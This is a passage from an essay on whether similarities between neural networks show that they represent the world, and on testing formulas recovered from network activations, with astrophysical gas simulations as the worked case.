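Even a complete match between networks would not show what they represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A state that responds to dogs, and to horses in poor light, could represent "dog" and sometimes be wrong, or it could represent "dog, or horse in poor light" and never be wrong. A second system that responds the same way would match the first perfectly on either reading, so the match can't settle which is correct. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying what each state does within the system. They think the present evidence supports only the claim that networks trained on large amounts of data develop similar useful structures.

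As with Perrin's measurements, agreement is better evidence if the methods could have failed independently. Shared data is the most obvious threat to that independence in the vision networks that Gröger and colleagues tested. One family, CLIP, learned from pictures with their captions, so its agreement with language networks is unsurprising. Another learned to sort pictures into categories that people had named. Two others, MAE and DINOv2, learned from pictures without labels. Their agreement with a language network is better evidence of a shared world, although people still chose what to photograph.

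Shared architecture is a less likely explanation for the agreement. Shuffling the captions leaves both networks unchanged, so any agreement that remains after the correction depends on which caption belongs to which picture. Architecture alone cannot supply that information, though similar architectures may learn the same patterns more readily. The shuffling test does not rule out shared data as an explanation, because training on captioned pictures would produce the same dependence.

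The hardest alternative to exclude is that the networks have learned human concepts. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that a network's structure may match the world only because it matches something else that does, such as language. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that language networks trained only on text tend to give similar activations to the names of similar colours. The networks may have learned this from how people use colour words, which reflects how colours look.

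This explanation does not rule out a shared reality, because people's concepts come partly from the world. But the networks would be learning about that reality through people, and would inherit people's mistakes. Tests could focus on cases where everyday language misdescribes the world. For instance, people often call koalas bears, but koalas are marsupials and are more closely related to kangaroos. If networks trained on text and networks trained on photographs both placed koalas beside bears, their agreement would be evidence about human habits, or about what koalas look like, and not about how animals are related.

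Williams does not conclude that language networks can represent only language. On the account Williams examines, a match between a network and the world counts as representation if the network exploits the match and doing so explains why it succeeds at a task. Whether networks trained only on text meet that condition is an open empirical question. Even if they do, a scientist trying to make a discovery also needs to know whether what the network represents is true.

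### Testing a discovery without the network

Hu and colleagues treat a mechanism found inside a network as a source of hypotheses about the world. They recommend testing those hypotheses independently of the analysis that produced them and, where possible, independently of the network. Neptune passed such a test, because Galle's telescope did not depend on Le Verrier's calculations, and Vulcan failed it. A mechanism found in a network can be useful before anyone tests the hypotheses it suggests. In *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025) argue that deep learning can give scientists a reason to pursue an idea, which requires less evidence than a reason to believe it.

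Internò and colleagues carried out a limited version of such a test on simulations of hot gas. They trained networks to predict how the gas would change, used a linear probe to read its internal energy from their activations, and searched for a formula that matched the probe's readings. For a turbulent layer of gas, they found

$$E\approx1.48\,P,$$

where $E$ is the energy per unit volume and $P$ is the pressure. The correct factor for this gas is 1.5. They then set the network aside and used the formula by itself on simulations with nine new cooling rates, where it followed the energy accurately.

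For exploding stars, the same procedure gave $E\approx0.35-0.06/(P+0.2)$, which would mean that the energy levels off as the pressure rises. This formula failed completely in 27 new environments. The network had also predicted the explosions poorly, so it contained little physics to find. Fine-tuning the whole network to predict the energy would have hidden this failure, because it cut the average error from 140% to 18% by training the network on the answer.

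In a third case, a formula passed such a test, but one of its terms is still in doubt. The formula for the internal energy $E$ of the outer layers of a red supergiant star was $E\approx1.45P+0.42\rho v^2$, where $P$ is the pressure, $\rho$ is the density and $v$ is the speed of the gas towards or away from the star's centre. It worked on three new stages of the star's life. Internò and colleagues defend the second term by arguing that it has the right units and corrects for the energy of the moving gas. But internal energy by definition excludes the energy of the gas's overall motion, so the term probably reflects something else that varies with that motion. Changing the speed in a simulation while keeping the pressure and density fixed would show whether the internal energy depends on speed.

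All three tests used simulations, and the programmers had built the relation between energy and pressure into the turbulent layer. Recovering that relation shows that the procedure can find a known law. To confirm a previously unknown law, researchers would have to measure the pressure and energy of a real gas.
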